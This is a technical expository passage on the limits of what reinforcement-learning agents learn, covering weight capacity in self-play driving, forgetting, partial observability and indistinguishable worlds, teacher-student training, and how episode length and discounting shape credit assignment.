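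A policy on its own can contain far less, even if it is perfect for its purpose. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions, about which an observer initially knows nothing. Each of the mⁿ possible policies is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 39,600 independent probabilities.

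Some agents also learn to predict what they will observe next. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes model-based methods, which use a model of the environment, from model-free ones, which look for good behaviour directly by trial and error. PPO is model-free. An agent that learns to predict its observations is corrected on every value in them, whether or not the value affects its reward, much as a language model is corrected on every token. OpenAI Five would have been corrected on about 16,000 values per step. Such an agent has many more bits to learn from, but it must still fit what it learns into its weights.

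### 660 million episodes in 596,000 weights

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a study from the University of Tartu, shows how little room the weights have to retain experience. One of its two policies trained on 630 years of driving, or about 20 billion seconds, in episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds. That makes roughly 660 million episodes, each a single vehicle's drive. The count is approximate because some collisions end a drive early.

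This policy has 596,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they occupy 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes, about as much as one photograph from a phone. Storing one separate bit about each episode, such as whether the car crashed, would take 35 times that space.

Networks can't use all 32 bits of a weight for storage. Researchers measure how much they can use by training them on random data, which has no patterns and so can only be memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-type language models. One of the models tested, with 667,000 weights, was close in size to the Tartu policy and stored 2.66 million bits. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

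Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that recurrent networks can store about 5 bits per weight. These networks are the closest match to the Tartu policy, which includes a recurrent component of a type they tested. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.8 bits per weight, for small networks similar to language models.

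| Bits per weight | Source | Capacity of 596,000 weights | Episodes per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Storage on disk | 19 million bits | 35 |
| 5 | Collins and colleagues | 3.0 million bits | 220 |
| 3.6 | Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues | 2.1 million bits | 310 |
| 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.5 million bits | 1,400 |

At 5 bits per weight, the policy could hold about 590 bytes for each year of driving, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Even that estimate is generous, because the networks in these experiments were trained to memorise and could see the same examples many times, whereas a policy in self-play continually sees new drives and gets no reward for remembering them.

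The limit applies to separate facts about separate drives, but the network can still learn something from every drive. A coin tossed 660 million times produces up to 660 million bits of results, but someone who only wants to predict the next toss can keep just a count of the heads, which fits into 30 bits. If most of the episodes confirm that cars moving fast need longer to stop, the network can benefit from all of them without using more space for each.

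By the same arithmetic, the weights cannot hold a table of correct responses. The Tartu policy chooses among 91 combinations of 7 accelerations and 13 steering angles, and recording one choice takes 6.5 bits. All 19 million bits could record the choices for fewer than three million situations. The training run contained about 200 billion steps, so the policy can drive competently only by treating very many situations alike.

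Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in language models trained on real text. The models memorised particular passages until their capacity was full. With larger datasets, they memorised less and relied more on general patterns. Reinforcement learning may not follow the same course, but a run with hundreds of episodes for every bit of capacity has far too many for the agent to memorise them all.

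### Why routine driving stops changing the weights

The steps that Gigaflow's filter drops are mostly ordinary driving, such as following a straight road between two junctions. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explain that the critic often predicted the outcome of these stretches accurately, so the advantages were too small to change the weights much.

The filter uses the absolute value of the advantage, so it keeps actions that turned out much better or much worse than expected. It may well discard a dramatic event that a person would probably remember for life. If a lorry is about to hit a stationary car from behind and the car can't get away, the critic predicts the crash, and no action makes much difference to the result. The advantage is therefore near zero in the final moments before the collision, which leaves this training method almost nothing to adjust.

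The filter drops routine driving only while the outcomes match the critic's predictions. If the policy started to drift out of its lane on straight roads, the outcomes there would no longer match, so those steps would have large advantages and return to the updates. This should help protect routine skills, at least in situations that the simulator still produces.

A simulator makes it easy to generate experience and discard most of it. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) notes that using data efficiently can save simulation time, but that data efficiency is often the limiting factor in a real environment, where experience accumulates only in real time.

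### How later training erases earlier skills

If the simulator stops producing a situation, nothing in the update rule protects what the agent learned from it. Later updates adjust the same weights for other purposes and can ruin the old skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names catastrophic forgetting and "implasticity", the failure to take in useful new information, as the two main obstacles to long-term learning.

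Ord writes that DeepMind hoped its early Atari system could use what it learned in one game to get better at others, but that training on one game usually impeded learning another. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite more encouraging work on language models from 2025, which found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples. That fits with the fact that reinforcement learning needs to change little in a model that is already capable. The finding may not apply to agents that start from random weights, which have to change much more.

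In self-play, an agent can forget strategies even though the rules of the game stay the same, because its opponents change. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only against its latest version. If that version favours rock, the agent learns to play paper, then scissors to beat its own paper, then rock again. At each stage it needs only one move to beat its latest version, and it loses what it learned a few stages before. To limit this kind of forgetting, Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play a fifth of its games against older versions. The system chose an older version more often if the current one could not yet beat it reliably.

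The driving systems vary their traffic in another way. All moving vehicles in the Tartu simulator use the current policy, but each one gets its own collision penalty, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Some vehicles are therefore penalized very little for crashing, even at the end of training. In the last tenth of one run, 49% of collisions involved a vehicle with a penalty below 0.1. The policy kept encountering reckless drivers, so training continued to reward whatever it had learned about avoiding them.

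Besides forgetting old skills, a network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One possible cause involves a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training makes such a unit output zero in every situation, updates no longer change its incoming weights, and it may never become useful again.

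Loss of plasticity, a general decline in a network's ability to learn, may be one reason the original OpenAI Five levelled off below the agent trained from scratch. The comparison can't distinguish this decline from the effect of old habits that were hard to unlearn, and the second agent also benefited from training settings the team had already worked out.

Once the developers freeze the weights for deployment, a copy no longer gains or loses skills through training. It keeps the skills the agent had after the last update, which may not include everything the agent could do halfway through training.

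### What kind of knowledge survives

The weights mostly retain dispositions, such as slowing down when the gap ahead closes, and the regularities that make them work. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes one such regularity in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers changed one detail of an observation at a time and recorded how the critic's prediction of future reward changed. They found that the critic used the agent's inventory to measure progress. An episode offers only a limited amount of reward, so a well-stocked agent has less left to earn. The critic learned this from many episodes and can apply it in any new one without a record of any game in which the inventory was full.

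Regularities that never affected reward influence a policy much less. The Tartu team did not penalise crossing the stop lines on its map, although the policies could observe them. When the team hid the lines in 63 test scenarios, the cars' yielding behaviour changed in only one. Thousands of simulated years of driving could produce the same result, because more driving does not train a policy to use the lines if using them earns no reward.

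Reward also doesn't determine which of several equally successful behaviours an agent learns. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when success earns 1 and failure 0, a policy that always repeats one successful solution scores exactly as well as one that uses all of them. Which policy training produces depends on where the run started and what the agent happened to try. Some of an agent's habits may therefore reflect accidents of its training rather than anything about its world.

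The weights are most likely to retain an event if it recurs during training. A simulator that starts every episode from the same position, or uses the same few maps, repeats the same details, and a network can learn them as it would any other regularity. The Tartu policies trained on one city with 436 kilometres of lanes and could have picked up peculiarities of its junctions. A near miss that happened once in 660 million drives shared its update with thousands of other transitions, and every later update could alter the same weights.

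## What limited sensing hides and what an agent can still infer

Even an agent with unlimited room in its weights could lack important facts about its world, because its observations leave them out. It can sometimes infer these facts from earlier observations. In other cases no amount of practice helps, and this can be proved.

### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model of such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

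- S, the states the world can be in
- A, the actions available to the agent
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the observations the agent can receive
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

The agent never receives the state itself. Two states are aliased if they produce the same observation, like two office corridors that look alike.

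An agent that keeps track of its past can often tell such states apart. Its belief state b gives the probability of each state, considering everything the agent has done and observed so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

$$
b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}
$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor O gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues note that once an agent has the correct belief state, no further detail about its past would improve its estimate of the current state.

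One example has four squares in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent can move east or west. One move in ten goes the wrong way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent can recognize the goal, but the other three squares look identical to it.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| After one move east, goal not seen | 10.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
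| After a second move east, goal not seen | 10.0% | 16.4% | 0% | 73.6% |

The agent's surroundings have looked the same throughout, but it now has good reason to turn west.

In a POMDP, an agent may fail to predict what happens next because of hidden state, sensor noise or randomness in the world. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) uses test tasks that illustrate the first two. In one, a cue at the start of a long corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, then disappears. The correct direction is hidden state, and the agent has to remember it. In another, a rover looks for good rocks with a sensor that becomes less accurate with distance. It can reduce its uncertainty by checking a rock several times or driving closer. Randomness would remain even with a perfect sensor. The agent in the four squares would see where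 each move had taken it, but could not predict which move would go wrong next.

The same behaviour can often be described as hidden state or as randomness. In the Tartu driving simulator, each colour of a traffic light lasts between 0.5 and 10 seconds. A program could pick the duration when the light turns red, which makes the time of the next change a hidden fact, or it could decide at every step whether to change the light, using suitable probabilities, which makes the time random. A car waiting at the light receives the same observations in either case.

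### Why training cannot separate two worlds that look the same

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) describes a system by listing, for every sequence of actions, the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow. The paper treats this list, which doesn't mention hidden states, as the system itself, so the two traffic-light programs would count as one system.

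For a learning agent, the list must also include rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) describes an agent that moves goods along a corridor of five cells. The agent earns a reward for loading at one end and unloading at the other, but it cannot observe whether it is carrying anything. At the unloading end, its observations are the same with or without a load, but its reward differs.

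Consider two worlds, A and B, in which every sequence of actions leads to the same probabilities of observations and rewards:

$$
P_A(o_{1:t}, r_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = P_B(o_{1:t}, r_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all sequences}
$$

The same training procedure starts in each world, with initial weights drawn in the same way.

1. The first observation has the same distribution in both worlds, so the policy's first action does too.
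2. After the same history and the same action, the next observation and reward also have the same distribution. Repeating this argument step by step covers the complete records of the first round of episodes.
3. The procedure computes new weights from the old weights, these records and its own random numbers. The new weights therefore have the same distribution in both worlds.
4. The next round starts from weights with the same distribution, so the argument applies again, for any number of rounds.

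Two runs may produce different weights by chance, but someone who examined the weights could only guess which world they came from. The argument holds for networks of any size, with or without working memory, after one simulated year or 9,500. In self-play, it applies to the joint record of all the agent's copies.

The proof requires an exact match. If the worlds differ slightly, more experience does help. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.1% of the time takes about a million tosses, which a simulator can easily run. But the match only has to cover what the agents try. If A and B differ only after an action that no copy ever takes, the training records are still the same.

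### The cart that might weigh 2 or 4 kilograms

A simple example is a cart on a straight track whose policy sets a throttle u between −1 and 1. The motor's maximum force is F and the cart's mass is m, so by Newton's second law the acceleration is a = uF/m. The cart senses only its acceleration. In world A, F is 10 newtons and m is 2 kg, and in world B both are doubled, to 20 newtons and 4 kg.

The acceleration is 5u in both worlds. Speed and distance follow from the acceleration, so a reward for stopping at a mark is also the same. After enough practice, an agent could stop either cart perfectly at the mark. Somebody then puts a 2 kg parcel on the cart.

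| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest acceleration, empty | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 5 m/s, empty | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Greatest acceleration with the parcel | 2.5 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| Stopping distance from 5 m/s with the parcel | 5 m | 3.75 m |

If a wall is 4 metres ahead, only the cart in world B can stop in time. Practice with empty carts could not have prepared the two policies differently.

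Robots face the same difficulty when they push objects. Song and Boularias (2020), in *A Probabilistic Model for Planar Sliding of Objects with Unknown Material Properties*, had a robot arm push objects such as a book, a hammer and a wrench across a table. Slow pushes reveal the product of mass and friction at each part of the object, but not the two values separately. After five pushes, the method had several models of each object that predicted its sliding about equally well but differed in how the weight was distributed.

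The difference mattered for the next task. The robot had to slide a flat object partly over the edge of the table to grip it, and the location of the weight determined whether the object would fall. Because the robot could not determine the weights from its pushes, Song and Boularias kept all the models, gave each a probability, and chose only positions where the object had a more than 90% probability of staying balanced. In simulation, this succeeded in all 100 trials, whereas the robot sometimes dropped the object when it planned with a single model.

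### Can assumptions, new actions or more history help?

An agent might start with assumptions about its world. Most carts of this size might weigh 2 kg, for example. Bayes' rule shows what its experience adds to them:

$$
\frac{P(A \mid \text{record})}{P(B \mid \text{record})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{record} \mid A)}{P(\text{record} \mid B)}
$$

When the worlds match, the last fraction is 1, so the odds don't change. The assumption may be correct, but experience with the empty cart provides no support for it.

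The simulator is one source of such assumptions for a trained policy. If nine in ten training carts are type A and some episodes include parcels, the policy learns to brake in a way that suits this mixture. This habit is useful to the extent that the policy meets carts in similar proportions after deployment.

New actions are a better answer, because they can make the proof's premise false. A cart that has just picked up the parcel could briefly apply full throttle and check whether it accelerates at 2.5 or 3.3 m/s². Driving differently without the parcel would not help. Engineers assess such experiments with Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of data can determine unknown quantities. For the logarithms of F and m, with sensor noise of standard deviation σ, the empty cart gives

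$$
I = \sum_t \frac{a_t^2}{\sigma^2} \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}
$$

The determinant of this matrix is zero for every sequence of throttle settings, because raising both the force and the mass by 1% leaves the acceleration unchanged. When the lighter cart carries the parcel, a 1% increase in the cart's own mass lowers the acceleration by only about 0.5%. An agent can therefore distinguish force from mass by comparing how the cart drives loaded and empty.

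In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) use this measure to choose commands for walking robots. They first estimate a robot's physical properties from ordinary movements. They then search for the sequence of commands that would yield the most information, run it on the robot and refine the estimates. Policies trained in the corrected simulator outperformed the baselines by 42–63% on various tasks, in some of which a four-legged robot carried a 4.7 kg load.

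Choosing actions cleverly doesn't help if every available action leaves the same ambiguity. Song and Boularias compared random pushes with pushes chosen because the candidate models' predictions differed most. Choosing pushes this way didn't clearly improve predictions of how the objects would slide, plausibly because none of the pushes could separate the effects of mass and friction.

Throwing an object reveals more than looking at it. Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, simulated boxes that looked identical but had different weights hidden inside. A recognition system could identify a box after observing a few throws, because the way a box tumbles depends on how its mass is distributed. Free flight does not reveal the total mass, since a heavier box with its mass distributed in the same proportions moves in the same way. Better sensors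 can settle such questions. *Estimation and Exploitation of Objects' Inertial Parameters in Robotic Grasping and Manipulation* (2019) describes a result for objects in contact with something else. Their motion reveals only the ratio of mass to rotational inertia if the contact forces are unknown, but reveals both quantities if the forces are known.

An agent also has no reason to learn the test unless its training rewards the results. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, so the best policy may include a detour to read a sign. A cart could learn to test its brakes after loading if its training included parcels, walls and enough time for the test.

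Longer histories resolve some ambiguities, such as the one in the four squares, but they cannot separate force from mass in the empty cart. Each additional second there yields another reading of 5u, which only makes the estimate of the ratio of force to mass more precise. Even when a history contains the answer, an agent may fail to use it. Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, tested agents on the children's game of turning over cards to find matching pairs. Two agents with working memory could not solve the game when they learned what to store from reward alone. A third agent, which also learned to predict its observations and stored compressed versions of them, found an optimal strategy.

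An agent that predicts every acceleration of its empty cart can still lack knowledge that matters. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) raises a philosophical objection to this, since it holds that someone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible tests knows everything about a system's state. On that view, the agent is missing nothing. But which tests are possible depends on what the agent can do and sense. Adding a parcel makes new tests possible, and their outcomes matter to anyone standing in front of the cart.

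### What the Tartu cars cannot sense

An agent's designers decide much of what it can observe. The Tartu policies from *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* receive the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects and the positions of the nearest 200 road elements, all within 100 metres. Two cars driving towards each other at 50 km/h each close that distance in 3.6 seconds. Up to 80 vehicles, plus pedestrians, start each episode in a square 200 metres wide, so the list of objects can leave out some that are nearby.

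The list does not label an object as a car or a pedestrian, because the perception software intended for the real vehicle doesn't make that distinction. The policy can often infer the class from an object's size and speed. But it cannot detect light poles in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator where the team tested its policies. CARLA describes each pole by a box that extends over the road, so the researchers left the poles out of the observations, and the cars occasionally hit them.

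Three properties of the car are hidden from the policy. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a coefficient of friction between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle, along with a steering gain and an acceleration gain between 0.9 and 1.1. It multiplies each of the policy's actions by the corresponding gain, so a car with a steering gain of 0.9 steers by 9 degrees when its policy selects 10. Gigaflow also varied how vehicles respond to steering and acceleration, but its policy received this information as an input.

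Training with varied hidden gains was crucial for driving in CARLA, where the policy does not control steering and acceleration directly and the car responds in more complicated ways than in the training simulator. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress.

A policy could cope with an unknown gain by estimating it from how the car responds, which requires some record of the past, or by correcting errors as they appear. One of the two Tartu policies has a recurrent state that could hold such an estimate. The other uses only the current observation, which is enough to correct errors. If the car turns too little, it is at a larger angle to the lane at the next step, and the policy can steer more. The success of varied gains therefore doesn't show that either policy knows what its gains are.

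Friction is harder to discover. The simulator limits a car's acceleration only when the policy demands more than the tyres can provide, and even the lowest friction allows 6.9 m/s². The reward penalises anything above 3 m/s². A car that avoids this penalty therefore receives the same observations at every friction value. On a bend with a radius of 20 metres, it could start to slide wide anywhere between about 42 and 57 km/h, depending on its friction, and driving gently gives it no evidence of where in that range its limit lies.

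### How hidden facts can still shape the weights

The indistinguishability proof assumes that the training procedure learns about the world only through the agent's observations and rewards. A simulator can easily provide more, because it has access to the simulated world's full state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) uses the term privileged information for variables that a simulator exposes but a physical robot cannot measure directly, such as contact forces or the exact shape of the ground. A designer can give this information to the critic, build it into the reward or train a teacher policy on it.

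The critic is a convenient place for this information because a deployed policy doesn't need a critic. If the cart trains with parcels in world A or B at random, a critic that doesn't receive the mass can't predict that the same braking will cause a crash in one episode and a safe stop in the next. A critic that receives the mass can predict both results, so the advantage estimates are less noisy.

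*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can receive any privileged signal that depends on the state and still yield unbiased estimates of the policy gradient. On average, the updates therefore move the policy towards whatever earns the most reward given its own limited inputs. A privileged critic can make learning faster and more reliable, but it doesn't let the policy distinguish situations that produce identical observations. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the method may help most when aliasing is common.

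The reward can convey a hidden fact that the policy's observations do not. Suppose the designers of the empty cart add a penalty for the force its motor exerts. The accelerations are still the same in both worlds, but full throttle now brings twice the penalty in world B, so a policy trained there learns to drive more gently. The two policies end up with different weights, even though neither has a sensor for force or mass. They don't need the penalty after training. Baisero and Amato note that rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use.

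This works only for facts that stay the same throughout training. If each episode takes place in world A or B at random, a single set of weights has to work in both, so training produces a compromise policy. To adapt, a copy has to infer which world it is in from what happens during the episode.

### Teachers that receive more than their students

Teacher-student training helps a policy make such inferences. It has become common for legged robots, which often have to walk without measuring the ground or their own load directly. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), two small networks, called encoders, each produce a short vector of numbers:

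$$
z^{\text{teacher}} = E_p(\text{privileged information}), \qquad z^{\text{student}} = E_o(\text{history of the robot's own sensing})
$$

The teacher policy learns by PPO and acts on the robot's current observation and the first vector. At the same time, the student's encoder learns to produce a vector that matches the teacher's by minimising the squared difference between them. The teacher and student share the network that chooses actions. On the real robot, the student's vector replaces the teacher's. *RAIWAY* (2026) describes an older version by Kumar and colleagues in which the teacher trains first and the student afterwards.

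In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), a four-legged robot carries two loose objects stacked on its back. The policy observes 45 numbers, including the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, its rotation, the direction of gravity and its previous action. The teacher's encoder and the critic receive 195, including contact forces at the feet, the height of the terrain, and the positions and physical properties of both objects. The student compresses its history into a recurrent state and has to infer what it can about the rest.

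The student can recover only what its history reveals. When a history fits several hidden facts, a student trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the teacher's vectors. Suppose a loaded cart's teacher learns to start braking 5 metres from a wall in world A and 3.75 metres in world B. If both worlds are equally common and the student cannot tell them apart, it will learn to brake at about 4.4 metres and will hit the wall in world A. Braking at 5 metres would be safe in both. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises that such a student should learn a robust response or receive additional sensors.

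Imitation also gives the student no reason to gather information. A teacher that receives the mass as an input doesn't need to test the brakes, so a student that only copies it won't learn to test them either. Further training on the task reward could teach the student to test them. Another remedy is to change the teacher. *RAIWAY* describes a method that trains the teacher and student together and keeps the teacher's vector predictable from the robot's own history.

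Small errors by a student can also accumulate, because they lead it into situations where it matches the teacher less well. *SOLO* (2026) addresses this in humanoid robots that must walk for long periods without interruption. Its reward includes the mismatch between student and teacher at the next step, which discourages actions that would increase that mismatch.

The same approach works for driving. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) first trained a teacher modelled on Gigaflow for 25 billion steps, using lists of objects and lanes. A student then learned from simple rendered images, and the teacher provided the path it would have taken in each situation the student got into. With a small image network, this method reached a given driving score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning from images. The main students trained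 for 150 million steps before the team adapted them to real camera images. That is 0.6% of the teacher's total, so most of the simulated experience behind these students comes from the teacher, which is not itself deployed.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the images can lack information the teacher uses. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a parked lorry, the teacher may brake because the pedestrian is on its list, while the student's image shows only the lorry. The student can learn to slow down near parked lorries, but not to brake only when someone is behind one.

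## How episodes shape what can be learned

Some facts escape an agent because its sensors miss them, and others because no episode lasts long enough for them to show. A car that drives for 40 seconds at a time never runs out of fuel. It doesn't follow that training can look only 40 seconds ahead, because the episode is just one of four time spans that limit what an agent learns:

- The episode runs from a reset to an end.
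- The discount horizon measures how far ahead rewards still count for much.
- The data segment is the stretch of play that the system sends to the learner in one piece.
- The gradient window is the number of consecutive steps through which an update traces how the weights affected the recurrent state.

### Four time spans in a game of Dota 2

In OpenAI Five, the longest of these spans is more than a thousand times the shortest.

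| Span | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| Episode (one game) | About 20,000 | About 45 minutes |
| Discount horizon | 6,300 | 14 minutes |
| Data segment | 256 | 34 seconds |
| Gradient window | 16 | 2.1 seconds |

A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its full value, where γ is the discount factor. Berner and colleagues define the horizon as

$$
H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}
$$

where T is the game time per step, here 0.133 seconds. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, which makes the horizon 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.

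Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less the further away they are. A reward 14 minutes away counts for 37% of its value, and at the start of a 20,000-step game, a reward at the end counts for about 4%. The team had begun with a horizon of one minute, at which the same reward would have counted for about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of its value. In a separate test, the researchers continued training a skilled agent that had a three-minute horizon, using longer horizons. Its win rate rose up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although the gains became smaller.

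### How credit passes beyond the window

Training could not work over such distances if each update had to wait for the reward. Instead, the critic's prediction at the edge of a segment stands in for everything that happens afterwards. For an action K steps before the edge, the advantage is approximately

$$
A_t \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^K V_{t+K} - V_t
$$

where V is the critic's prediction of future reward. Suppose that only winning earns a reward, worth 1, and that a successful fight raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.6. The actions that won the fight get an advantage of about 0.1 within seconds, even if the game goes on for another five minutes.

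The critic has to learn these predictions first, starting from the end of the game and working backwards. The final segment contains the actual result. Once the critic can predict that result from the start of the final segment, the segment before it ends with an informative prediction, and so on back through the roughly 78 segments of a game. OpenAI Five's settings gave most weight to about the next 20 steps, so the predictions spread back in shorter stages, perhaps a thousand of them. But the run had more than 220,000 iterations, and the heroes also earned rewards during the game for things like collecting resources.

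Raiman and colleagues used the same method to train small networks to predict future events from the agent's recurrent state. They found evidence of plans for events 30 to 90 seconds ahead, even though the updates that produced this state went through a window of only 2.1 seconds.

The method fails when an action's effect appears in neither the observation nor the recurrent state, because the critic's prediction stays the same and the action gets no credit. The short gradient window makes this more likely, because no update directly connects storing a memory with using it more than 16 steps later. The agent learns to store something early only if storing it also helps within the window, for example by improving the critic's next prediction.

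### What an agent can learn about the time after a cut

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a widely used software library for building environments, which distinguishes two ways for an episode to end. Termination depends on the state, as when a car crashes or reaches its goal. Truncation depends on the clock: the episode could have continued, but the time ran out. The learner's target for the critic at the last step depends on which it was:

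$$
\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma V(o') & \text{if a time limit truncated it} \end{cases}
$$

Here o′ is the observation after the last action. Termination sets the value of the future to zero, whereas truncation keeps the critic's estimate of it.

Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would put it into the wall a moment later, because a crash after the finish wouldn't reduce its reward. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent drives as though the race will continue, which is somewhat slower but safer.

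In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in two ways. When they made the time limit part of the task and gave the robot a clock, it learned to hop forward efficiently and then throw itself forward just before time ran out. When they treated the limit as a truncation of a task that would otherwise continue, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

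Programmers can easily use the wrong value after a truncated step, because the records of many episodes often lie end to end in memory and the next entry belongs to a different episode. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, warns against using that entry's value to estimate the rest of the truncated episode. Doing so would base one car's expected rewards on another car's situation. The end of a data segment needs separate treatment because the recording stops there while the episode continues.

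*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* trained its driving policies in episodes of 20, 30 or 40 seconds and treated the time limits as truncations. But a collision terminated the drive of any car whose collision penalty was at least 0.5, so the car incurred the penalty and also lost all the reward it could still have earned.

These policies can therefore account for a future that no training drive reached. The critic's estimate at the 40-second cut comes from other drives that passed through similar situations earlier in their run. A car 40 seconds into its drive faces much the same traffic as a car that has just started, so the critic can estimate the value of a long future from short stretches of driving. This works for following a lane or giving way because the relevant situations recur.

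The critic can't account for fuel, wear or reputation, because it estimates the value of a situation only from the information it receives. The policies' observations include no fuel gauge or record of wear, and the other cars have no record of who cut in front of them yesterday. Running out of fuel also has no bad consequences in this simulator.

A designer can also vary how episodes start instead of making them longer. Suppose the designer adds a fuel tank that lasts ten hours. If every 40-second drive starts with a full tank, the level never falls below about 99.9%. But if each drive started at a random level and the policy could see the gauge, some cars would run dry within seconds. The critic would learn to give low values to nearly empty tanks, which would lower the values of somewhat fuller tanks in turn, much as results spread backwards through a game of Dota 2. The agent would also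 need a discount horizon long enough to make a detour for fuel worthwhile half an hour in advance. If the policy couldn't see the gauge, running dry would look like a random breakdown.

### What can go into the weights

Episodes also determine where an agent can keep what it learns. Let c stand for some fact about the world, such as the location of a reward, and h for everything the policy can use when it acts: the current observation and whatever its working memory holds. The probability that it takes action a is

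$$
P(a \mid c) = \sum_h \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\, P(h \mid c)
$$

The weights θ are the same in every episode. If c never changes, training can fit the weights to it, and the agent needs no evidence of c. If c changes between episodes, it can affect the action only through h. The agent then has to sense c, remember it from earlier in the episode, or find it out again by trial and error.

In a maze with two arms, the agent walks down a corridor to a junction and turns left or right. One arm contains a reward.

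| Where the reward is | What the weights can hold | Chance that the first turn is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | "Turn left" | 100% |
| On the side where a light flashed at the entrance | "Turn to the side of the light" | 100% if working memory holds the side, otherwise 50% |
| Left or right at random, with no sign | "Try one arm, then the other" | 50% |

In general, an agent that guesses c from h as well as possible is right with probability

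$$
\sum_h \max_c P(c)\, P(h \mid c)
$$

If no sign distinguishes the arms, h is the same for both, and the formula reduces to the probability of the more common side. If the reward is on the left in 70% of episodes, an agent can learn to try the left arm first and be right 70% of the time. The weights can store how often each case occurs and a good way to search, but even nine thousand years of practice would not let them store which arm holds the reward in the current episode.

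*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) tested a more elaborate version of the maze with the light. An agent sees a coloured square for five seconds, collects apples in another room for 30 seconds, and then has to pick the square of the same colour from four on a wall. An ordinary recurrent agent did only slightly better than chance. An agent that had an external memory and learned to reconstruct its observations solved the task. When it reached the last room, it retrieved what it had stored in its first few steps.

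How far back an agent can remember and how far ahead it counts rewards are separate limits. This agent's discount horizon was only 1.67 seconds, but the agent could still use something it had observed more than 30 seconds earlier because the reward came soon after the final choice.

In a harder version, the agent had to find the coloured square in a two-room maze before the apple phase, so the long gap was now between looking for the square and being rewarded for it. Agents with a short horizon had no reason to look. Agents with a horizon of about 33 seconds learned the task, but more slowly when the apples also gave rewards, and not at all when those rewards varied so much that they obscured the benefit of having looked. Hung and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses the agent's memory retrievals to assign credit directly to the earlier moment.

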